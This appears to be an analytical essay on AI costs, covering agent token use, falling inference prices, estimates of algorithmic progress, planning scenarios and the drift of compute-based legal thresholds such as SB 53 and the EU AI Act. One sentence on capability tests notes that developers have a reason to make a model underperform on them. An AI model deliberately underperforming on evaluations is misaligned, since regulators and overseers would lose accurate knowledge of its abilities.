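Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. An agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens per problem as a typical multi-turn conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question.

Most of these are input tokens. At each step the agent reads a file, runs a command or edits code, and the model processes the whole session history again. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has taken in 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 2.6 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. Sellers charge less for input the model has already processed, a discount known as caching, but Bai and colleagues found that input still made up most of the cost.

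The cost of a single task is also hard to predict. Two runs of the same problem could differ by a factor of up to 30, although the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The most expensive runs were no more accurate than mid-priced ones, and in them agents repeatedly reopened and re-edited the same files. All the models tested underestimated their own token use, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39 at best.

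A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per task if it uses many tokens. Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 and solved the fewest problems of any model in the study.

The number of tokens needed for a fixed task, however, has been falling. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog summary of Epoch AI's work, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27 percent on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score. The saving in dollars may be smaller, because the two models had different prices. Tokens per task are rising overall because people give models longer and harder tasks and choose models that reason for longer.

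Whether this makes AI more expensive relative to human work is a separate dispute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, pointed out that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has grown exponentially, but that the cost may have too. If tasks get three times longer each year and cost three times as much, an hour of human work still costs the same to automate. If the cost grows faster than the length, the newest abilities may be too expensive to use widely.

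Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a higher cost per task isn't a problem in itself, because a week-long job also costs more than an hour-long one when a person does it. Redwood Research attributes a gain to inference scaling only if the AI's cost rises as a fraction of the human cost. This is the right comparison for deciding whether AI will replace paid work, but a safety institution with a fixed budget still has to pay the larger bill, however cheap the AI is compared with a person.

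### Demand for tokens and the supply of them

Price forecasts also depend on whether chip supply can keep up with demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens all the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, the company's newest generation, could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. A chip first processes the prompt, at a speed limited by how fast it can do arithmetic, and then generates the answer token by token, at a speed limited by how fast it can read from memory. Epoch AI modelled both stages and adjusted its calculations to fit 111 real test runs.

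How many tokens the chips could produce depends heavily on the length of the prompt. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

Demand is harder to measure. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Some software engineers at Apple may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, or $75,000 over 250 working days. Epoch AI calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as these companies do, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. It estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year, based on Google's figures and an estimate for all providers.

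At those growth rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold a year. With the lowest demand estimate and the shortest prompts, demand would take over four years to match supply. With the highest estimate and typical coding prompts, it would take less than five months, and with the longest prompts, demand is already eight times supply. The estimates therefore allow for a shortage now or in 2030. The earlier dates look more likely because prompts are getting longer. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that long agent sessions now make up most commercial inference traffic.

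Supply has grown faster than the number of chips suggests. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power served about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Supply still grew less than half as much as demand. Usage inside the leading developers is growing even faster. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That rate can't last long, because a year of it would multiply usage by about 4,000.

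### Forecasts compared with what buyers paid

In November 2024 the venture capital firm a16z predicted that inference costs would keep falling, though perhaps more slowly than before. The prediction was right about the price per token. Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026) quotes data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, showing that the average price businesses paid fell fourfold in a year. The figure is second-hand, and some of the fall may reflect a change in what businesses buy, since agents use a lot of cheap cached input. If those businesses' token use also grew tenfold in the year, in line with the global estimate, their bills would have risen 2.5-fold.

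Epoch AI's median, a 50-fold fall per year, would have been a worse forecast in early 2025. If costs actually fell 5- to 10-fold over the following year, a budget based on that median would have been 5 to 10 times too small by the end of it, even for the same work.

Prices within a product tier have fallen more slowly still. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but that the price of a cheap model halves every 1.10 years (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and that of a mid-range model every 1.55 years (1.6-fold). These rates are lower than the fixed-performance rates partly because today's cheap model is much better than the cheap model of two years ago. A buyer who upgrades within the same tier gets most of the improvement as higher quality rather than a lower price.

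In May 2026, the list price per million output tokens was $30 for GPT-5.5, a frontier model, and $4 for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, Kimi K2.6 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier. A buyer willing to use a model nine months behind the frontier could therefore pay less than a seventh of the price per token. Serving a model faster also costs more. SemiAnalysis estimates that the hardware cost of serving GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, rises from $0.04 to $0.18 per million tokens when each user gets 274 tokens per second instead of 152.

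Epoch AI forecast in May 2026 that a shortage would push up the price of tokens from large models. Chip rents did rise, and the newsletter FutureParty reported in April that rents for Blackwell chips had nearly doubled. Anthropic reduced users' quotas at busy times. But the price war that Phillips described pushed token prices down. The shortage seems to have shown up first in rents and rationing, so a buyer who watched only token prices would have missed it.

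### Why inference spending weakens rules based on training size

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the think tank GovAI, Ord (2025) argued that the size of a training run, which compute thresholds measure, becomes a worse guide to what a model can do as more of its performance comes from inference. He cited research suggesting that, within limits, using ten times more inference on a task improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more training. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference. The smaller training run is below the thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10^25 FLOP) and California's law (10^26 FLOP).

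Training the smaller model and boosting it is cheaper for someone with relatively few tasks to run. At the late-November price of $205 million for 10^26 FLOP, the smaller training run costs about $2 million and the larger one about $2 billion. If an ordinary task costs one cent to run, the boosted version costs $100, and the small model stays cheaper up to roughly 20 million tasks. Someone who wants only 1,000 answers would pay about $2.1 million in total, while a company serving a billion requests would spend far less by training the larger model. Ord makes the same point about misuse, since a person seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks.

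The expense also limits the harm. If a model needs 100 times as much inference compute to reach a given ability, its owner can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips, so its effect on the world builds up more slowly.

Ord treats inference during training separately because it counts towards a training threshold. A developer can have a model think at length about a problem, train a new model to give the same answer quickly, and then repeat the process with the new model. Ord is concerned that a company could make its internal models much more capable without outsiders knowing, because the EU's threshold requires oversight only once a developer puts a model on the market.

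In an earlier version, published by Forethought as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord wrote that inference scaling could "derail" governance based on training thresholds. By October he had softened this to "potentially undermine", and he argued against abandoning thresholds because large models also benefit from extra inference and the most capable models will probably still be large.

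*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that returns to inference diminish and that performance stops improving beyond a certain number of tokens. The agents that Bai and colleagues studied followed this pattern. If a small model levels off well below the performance of a large one, more inference will not close the gap. This is a good reason to doubt that most tasks today can benefit from 10,000 times more inference. But the point at which performance levels off rises as developers find better ways to use inference. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times more computation than the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

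Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Ord's related argument that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them make use of longer outputs, so the gains come with a lasting rise in running costs. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given capability falls quickly and that the data on reinforcement learning is limited. Falling costs are reassuring for the price of AI services, but they make the problem for thresholds worse. If inference gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, the $100 task costs $10 to $20 a year later, and many more people can afford the extra inference that raises a small model above its usual capability.

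It's hard to tell how much of this has already happened. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP, which fits Ord's prediction that training compute would become a less reliable guide to a model's ability. But better training methods would have the same effect, and the disclosure doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The law mostly doesn't account for inference yet. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference. According to Ord, the EU's separate code of practice does require developers to take inference into account. Inference is also harder to monitor than training. A cloud provider can notice one customer renting thousands of chips for three months, but inference arrives as many small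 requests, often generated by software, and people who run open-weight models on their own machines don't use a provider at all.

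## Choosing the range of costs to plan for

Forecasts of AI costs have been both too high and too low by large multiples, so an institution meant to last several years has to work across a range of costs. It needs separate ranges for frontier training runs, training to a fixed level of ability, and inference, because the forecast errors for each have differed in size.

### Turning past errors into a range

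Forecast errors are easiest to compare as multiples, so a planner can find the range by multiplying and dividing the central forecast by the error they want to allow for.

That allowance has to grow with the length of the forecast. A forecaster whose yearly growth rate is wrong by a factor of 2 will be off by a factor of 2 after one year, 4 after two and 32 after five. If each year's error is instead independent of the last, the errors partly cancel, and the total error after t years is about 2^√t, or 2.7 after two years. The worst misses on record came from wrong growth rates, so it's safer to assume that errors compound. Extending the 3.4-month doubling for five years gave costs 400 to 3,000 times too high, which is an error of 3.3 to 5 times every year.

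Published confidence intervals tend to be too narrow for planning. Cottier and colleagues' interval for cost growth, 2.0 to 2.9 times a year, implies that frontier runs will cost 4 to 8 times as much in two years. But Grok 4 may have cost 2.8 times what their trend implied, and Amodei's two-year forecast for 2025 was 6 to 14 times too high. A two-year range for the cost of a frontier run should therefore extend at least from about one-sixth of the trend value to 2.5 times that value.

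Forecasts of inference costs need a wider margin for error. Epoch AI's median estimate, a 50-fold fall per year, would have been off by a factor of 5 to 10 within one year. For the cost of reaching a fixed capability, DeepSeek-V3 is the only good check so far, which isn't enough to establish a typical error. The best substitute is the spread among estimates of algorithmic progress, which is very wide.

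### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The best-known early estimate comes from a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. By that estimate, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. The study covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the range as two- to sixfold a year.

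A newer estimate, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is about sixfold. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. They got k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, so the computation needed falls by a factor of 5.9 a year.

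The result is very sensitive to k. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold fall. With statistical error included, the range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. For the models with the best methods, rather than the most capable ones, the researchers estimated a ninefold yearly fall, with a range of threefold to fortyfold.

The highest of the three estimates, a 16- to 60-fold fall per year in the training computation needed to reach a given score, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, then fitted a line. The median across scores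 was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was close to 60-fold. Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

A critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Many people in the field believe their developers made up for weaker methods with huge amounts of computation, so later developers could match them with much less computation even if the field hadn't improved much. When the author reran the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim, but still thought the average moved too much for the loss of two data points and preferred the median. Their forecasts for the following year were fairly close, about 20-fold from the author and 13-fold from the critic.

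The critic's general worry is sound, as an example from Ho and colleagues illustrates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold improvement were repeated every month, the improvement over a year would be 5^12, or about 240 million times.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 16- to 60-fold figure measures catching up, so it includes distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate to measure how much the frontier gains from better methods. A regulator worried about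 newcomers should use the catch-up rate, since newcomers can distill existing models.

Some of the measured fall in training costs also comes from moving computation from training to inference. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth of the computation to train. But it writes much longer answers, which makes it more expensive to run.

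There are good arguments that even threefold overstates how fast researchers invent better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6-fold in a training run of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold in one of 3×10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain since the LSTM is over 20,000-fold. Nearly all of it comes from the Transformer and from a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. As training runs grew, developers got more out of these two ideas without inventing anything new. The extrapolation is the weak point, because no experiment went above 10^18 FLOP.

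*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is even more sceptical. It estimates that, apart from those two ideas, better core algorithms have probably produced less than a tenfold saving since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, and that better data explains much of the rest. The nanochat program can train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for $73 instead of about $43,000. That 600-fold fall over seven years averages only 2.5-fold a year, including savings from cheaper hardware.

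Efficiency gains that depend on scale needn't distort a developer's own figures much. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies compare the compute used to train a new model with the compute last year's methods would have needed to match it. In his invented example, the new model takes 3×10^25 FLOP and last year's methods would have taken 10^26, a gain of about 3.3. If the company had tested the new methods at last year's smaller scale, it would have found a gain of 2.5. The bias is small because the runs in the two measurements differ only threefold in size, whereas academic studies compare runs that differ by a factor of many thousands.

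Kaplan's disclosure suggests an error in the opposite direction. If outsiders have overestimated the computation used for recent models more than for older ones, they have underestimated how much methods have improved.

In his review, Ho found estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess was tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, though he said it might change from day to day.

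Sixfold a year is a reasonable central figure for planning. It's below Ho's best guess, but the one good cost comparison supports a lower figure. Costs fell 4.6-fold a year from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3, including the effect of cheaper hardware, though V3 was somewhat better. Sixtyfold, just above the top of Ho's interval, is a reasonable extreme.

### The four planning cases in numbers

The figures below are for the end of 2028. They start from a training run the size of Grok 4's at the late-November 2026 rental price, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and a task that costs $1 to run today.

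| Quantity | Now | Trend | Rise | Collapse | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier run cost | $1 billion | $5.8 billion | $15 billion | $5.8 billion | $1 billion |
| FLOP to train to a fixed ability | 10^26 | 2.8×10^24 | 1.1×10^25 | 2.8×10^22 | 2.8×10^24 |
| Fixed-capability cost | $205 million | $2.9 million | $23 million | $29,000 | $2.9 million |
| Inference cost of a fixed task | $1 | 2 cents | 11 cents | 0.04 cents | 2 cents |

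In **Trend**, the cost of frontier training runs grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 6. Each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation every year. The inference cost of a fixed task falls by a factor of 7 a year, near the middle of the recent 5- to 10-fold range.

**Rise** assumes that developers carry out their plans for bigger runs but computing stops getting cheaper. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post by Vladimir_Nesov, projects that frontier runs will grow 15-fold from 2026 to 2028, from 1.3×10^27 to 2×10^28 FLOP. If chips kept improving at the usual pace, the cost of a frontier run would rise about 4- to 8-fold, which is close to Trend. At constant prices, it would rise 15-fold. The post predates Anthropic's disclosure, and its 2026 starting point now looks too high, but its growth rate isn't extreme, since training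 computation has recently grown fivefold a year, which would mean 25-fold over two years. For fixed-capability and inference costs, Rise assumes a threefold yearly gain from better methods and none from hardware.

Rise also includes a loss of capital, in which few developers can pay for a frontier run even if it costs no more than before. A simple way to plan for this is to suppose that developers can raise no new money for a year.

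**Collapse** applies the sixtyfold rate for two years in a row, along with Epoch AI's old median of fiftyfold for inference. This is a severe test, but even one sixtyfold year followed by a sixfold one gives a fixed-capability cost of about $290,000, which a great many people could afford. These figures assume the trainer already knows the method, and they may be too low for small runs if much of the progress depends on scale.

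In **Shift**, the largest run stays at its current size while total compute spending triples each year, which is OpenAI's recent rate and slower than Anthropic's. There could be enough chips for this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If world supply keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and prices hold steady, two years of threefold growth would raise that share to only 13 to 20 percent. Money is the tighter limit, because OpenAI's spending would rise from about $50 billion a year to $450 billion.

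Anthropic's larger run, due in January 2027, could change the starting point. Vladimir_Nesov guessed at its size in a reply to backslashN. If that guess is right, the run would cost about $3 billion at late-November rents. Every figure in the top row should then triple, and the small runs of 2026 would look more like a pause than a Shift.

### What could cause each case

Shortages are the most direct cause of Rise. Training requires chips, fast memory and electric power, and a shortage of any of them makes computing more expensive or delays it. The 38 percent rise in contract rents over five months of 2025 and 2026 is a mild example. A shortage needn't stop the largest developers from growing, because they can outbid everyone else. According to Epoch AI, the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Smaller developers,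 universities and testing bodies would feel the shortage first.

Financing can fail even when chips are plentiful. Developers sign contracts for computing power years before they earn the revenue to pay for it, and Anthropic's commitments of over $900 billion are many times its current annual revenue. If sales fall short, a developer in that position has to raise money on whatever terms investors offer.

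A new training method can break a trend within months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models emerged. Ho and colleagues showed that extending the trend from September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's models. Reasoning models also moved spending towards reinforcement learning and inference, which pushed costs towards Shift. Anthropic now reports how it divides its computing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which should make such a move easier to notice, at least at Anthropic.

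AI-run research could produce Collapse by speeding up the search for better methods. When McCandlish explained Anthropic's disclosure, he credited much of the recent improvement to algorithms, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He said progress could accelerate without much larger runs as AI takes over more of the research.

There is some evidence that this has started. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR described much of that evidence as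 open to several interpretations. People working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged "very-high-effort" code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

It is unclear whether the acceleration could sustain itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if two returns both exceed 1. The first is how quickly AI becomes able to do more kinds of research task, which he estimates at 3.45. The second is how quickly each chip's research output grows on tasks AI can already do. He estimates this at 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52, so it could easily be above or below 1. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations.

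### Why the cases are not independent

A financial bust could produce Rise and then something close to Collapse. At first, investors pull back, the cost of capital goes up, and developers without cash postpone their next models. But the data centres they ordered keep opening, and owners with loans to repay rent out idle chips for whatever they can get. If the rent on an H100 fell from $2.95 an hour to $1, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $69 million instead of $205 million. After a year of sixfold progress in methods, matching that model would cost $12 million. Established developers would be short of money just as training became much cheaper for newcomers. If demand later recovered, chipmakers that had cut production might be unable to meet it, and rents would rise again.

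Shift can also lead to Collapse. In Tadepalli's model, research runs on inference computing, so a developer that moves its budget from larger training runs to AI researchers may find better methods sooner. But if much algorithmic progress depends on scale, that progress should slow once training runs stop growing. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training computation, and Ho thinks better data is the likelier explanation. This suggests progress can continue through a Shift, at least for a while.

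An institution may therefore face two cases in quick succession, or both at once in different parts of the industry. Designers should test at least the sequence of Rise followed by cheap chips, because any design that responds to Rise by assuming newcomers have gone away would do badly once chips become cheap.

### Whether to attach probabilities

The case for assigning probabilities is that protection costs money and somebody has to decide how much to buy. A safety funder that prepares equally for every case will waste some of its budget on unlikely ones. People who refuse to give numbers usually have some in mind, and stating them lets others check them later. Stating numbers can also narrow a dispute. In the debate over the 60-fold analysis, the two sides seemed far apart until each wrote down a forecast.

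However, the probabilities depend heavily on inputs that nobody can measure well. If uncertainty about yearly progress follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Ho's best guess of 10-fold, with an interval of 2 to 50, gives about an 8 percent chance of progress at 60-fold or faster. The 60-fold analysis led its author to an overall estimate of 20-fold, with an interval of 2 to 200, which gives about 27 percent under the same assumption. Tadepalli's 49 percent is even less stable. Self-sustaining acceleration never happens in the fifth of his simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency, but it happens in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

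Planning without probabilities avoids false precision. A designer can compare designs by regret, meaning how much worse each one does in a case than the best design for that case. The weakness is that the result depends on which cases are included, and choosing them involves implicit judgements about how likely they are. If the Collapse case assumed that costs fell a thousandfold each year, it would dominate every decision, and the designer would have to judge it too unlikely to matter before leaving it out.

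Rough probabilities can help decide how much to spend on protection, provided they come with a range and nobody uses a low number to rule out a case altogether. For Collapse, using 8 percent rather than 27 could change the size of a reserve fund. But laws and safety commitments should be designed to work in that case at either probability, since even 8 percent is a high chance of failure for an institution meant to prevent catastrophes.

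## Setting legal thresholds as the cost of capability changes

A legal threshold determines which models or companies an AI law covers. Nearly all the thresholds in force are fixed numbers. At recent rates of algorithmic progress, a fixed number can become badly outdated in about the time a legislature needs to pass a new one.

### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk.

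Most duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) apply only if a model passes a compute test and its developer passes a revenue test, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). One of those duties is to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. In the definitions published by the California Department of Technology, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

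New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe both as inspired by SB 53. But the first version of New York's RAISE Act used a different test, based on training costs of about $100 million, and also covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build, judging by the comparison of state bills in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

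The $100 million figure also appears in SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train.

### How quickly a fixed line drifts

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If better methods divide that requirement by r each year, it falls to 10^25 after

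months = 12 × log 10 ÷ log r

The table applies this formula to three rates of progress. The last column shows how much computation a developer would need in December 2026 to match what 10^26 FLOP achieved when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

| Yearly fall in FLOP required | Months from 10^26 to 10^25 | Needed now to match 10^26 at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 | 2.7×10^25 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 1.2×10^25 |
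| 60-fold | 7 | 8×10^23 |

At the central sixfold rate, the compute needed to match the abilities legislators had in mind in 2025 is already well below California's threshold. Large developers' models can fall below it too. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 FLOP to train, so they may not count as frontier models under SB 53, even though Anthropic easily passes the revenue test.

Falling compute requirements have been eroding the EU's threshold for longer. If those requirements fall sixfold a year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 now takes about 1.5×10^23 FLOP, or $300,000 at late-November rental prices. People have used models of that level for years without a catastrophe, which makes the erosion less alarming. It will matter once a dangerous ability can be trained with less compute than the threshold.

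A threshold in dollars goes out of date even faster, because cheaper chips add to the gains from better methods. In the Trend case, a model that costs $205 million to train today would cost less than $100 million in four months and less than $5 million in 21 months. According to the bill's text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, SB 1047 would have adjusted its threshold each year for consumer price inflation. That would have raised the threshold by a few percent a year, while the cost of a fixed capability fell by almost 90 percent a year.

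SB 1047 also valued computation at the average market price of cloud computing, so its coverage would have depended on chip rental prices. On H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs less than $100 million once rental prices fall below about $1.44 per chip per hour, and the cheapest one-year contracts in October 2025 were only a cent above that. If two developers had trained identical models a year apart, the bill could have covered only one of them.

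### How many models will pass a fixed line

A fixed line can also cover too much. As frontier runs get bigger, more developers pass a given number of FLOP, including many who are well behind the leaders. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP:

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 |
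| Median | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of training runs. It then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010. In the median scenario, training computation grows 4.6-fold a year and the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. In the conservative scenario, spending levels off at $30 billion, and only one or two developers can sustain it.

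The starting point now looks too high, given Anthropic's disclosure, but other features of the method lower the count. The method leaves out unannounced models and counts variants built on the same base model as one. It also misses more models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable enough to count.

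Even the conservative scenario has six times as many models above the threshold in 2030 as in 2027. A government body required to test every covered model probably couldn't keep up with that increase, but a law that only requires developers to publish documents could still work.

Raising the threshold would reduce the workload but worsen the drift. In Trend, the computation used in the largest runs grows about 3.4-fold a year. To follow the frontier, a regulator would have to raise a 10^26 threshold to about 1.1×10^27 by the end of 2028. To keep covering a capability that takes 10^26 today, the regulator would instead have to lower it to 2.8×10^24. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 400, so a regulator can't achieve both goals with a single threshold.

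Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, which is California's threshold. A proposal in the United States would set a threshold lower than California's, at 10^25.

### What else a law could measure

This table gives the main effect of each measure in the four planning cases. "Today's ability" means an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP and costs $205 million to train.

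| Measure | Trend | Rise | Collapse | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP (10^25 line) | Today's ability falls below in 15 months | Just above the line at the end of 2028 | Falls below in 7 months | As in Trend, and gains from inference don't count |
| Training cost ($100 million line) | Falls below in 4 months | Falls below in 8 months | Falls below in 2 months | Falls below in 4 months |
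| Company revenue | Covers established developers, and more each year | Can lose a developer whose sales collapse | Misses most newcomers | Still covers the large developers |
| Research spending | Covers developers before they have sales | Can lose a developer that cuts its budget | Misses most newcomers | Works best here |
| Tested capability | Works, with more models to test each year | Works, with few models to test | Covers newcomers if anybody tests them | Works if the test allows enough inference |
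| Rank among developers | Steady workload | Steady workload | Misses everyone below the cut | Depends on whether the ranking uses run size or spending |

SB 53 contains a useful checklist for comparing them. When the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

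**Training computation** does well on the first two points and badly on the third. Developers plan their runs in advance, so they know roughly how many FLOP they will use. But Ansari found that the EU, the UK and the revoked US executive order all relied on figures that developers reported, with no independent way to check them. Counting rules also differ. The EU includes computation used to generate synthetic data, which SB 53's definition doesn't mention, so a model trained on another model's outputs could have a higher official total in the EU than in California.

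**Revenue** is the easiest measure to verify because companies already keep audited accounts. But revenue lags capability, so a developer with billions from investors and few customers would fall outside SB 53's main duties. MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers whose accounts Denain and Wu studied, each spent well over $100 million on R&D computing in a year when its revenue was far below $500 million.

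A threshold based on **research spending** would cover companies like these sooner. A Michigan bill described by the Reason Foundation would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, regardless of how much computation it used. This kind of test also keeps working in Shift, because it counts spending on experiments and reinforcement learning. Companies have some freedom in what they label as research, so the law would have to define the term. The law should also keep a developer covered for a few years after its spending or revenue drops, since a company in financial trouble still has its models.

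**Tested capability** is closest to what the law is meant to control, but it has practical problems that the other measures don't. A developer can't know the result before training, so the test is a poor basis for duties that apply during training. The result also depends on how much inference the tester pays for, so a model that fails a task at $1 a try may succeed at $100. A developer that wants to avoid regulation also has a reason to make its model perform badly on the test.

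A threshold based on **rank** fixes the number of companies a regulator has to deal with. A California bill announced in December 2026 would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can use for AI that improves itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*. Rank suits that purpose because the worry is about who is moving fastest. It's a poor way to control a fixed danger, because an ability that only the top five developers have today might be available to the fiftieth in two years.

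The better design combines a company test with a capability test. The company test should cover everything a large developer builds, including models under 10^26 FLOP, and the capability test should cover any other developer whose model can perform any task on a list of dangerous ones. A low FLOP threshold can then determine who has to run the capability test. SB 53 does roughly the opposite, because most of its duties apply only if a model passes both a size test and a revenue test. The legislature knew about part of this gap and warned, in findings reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may require another law.

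In a full Collapse, even the combined design would leave a lot uncovered, because nobody can require a test of a model that someone secretly trained for $29,000.

### The Hugging Face incident

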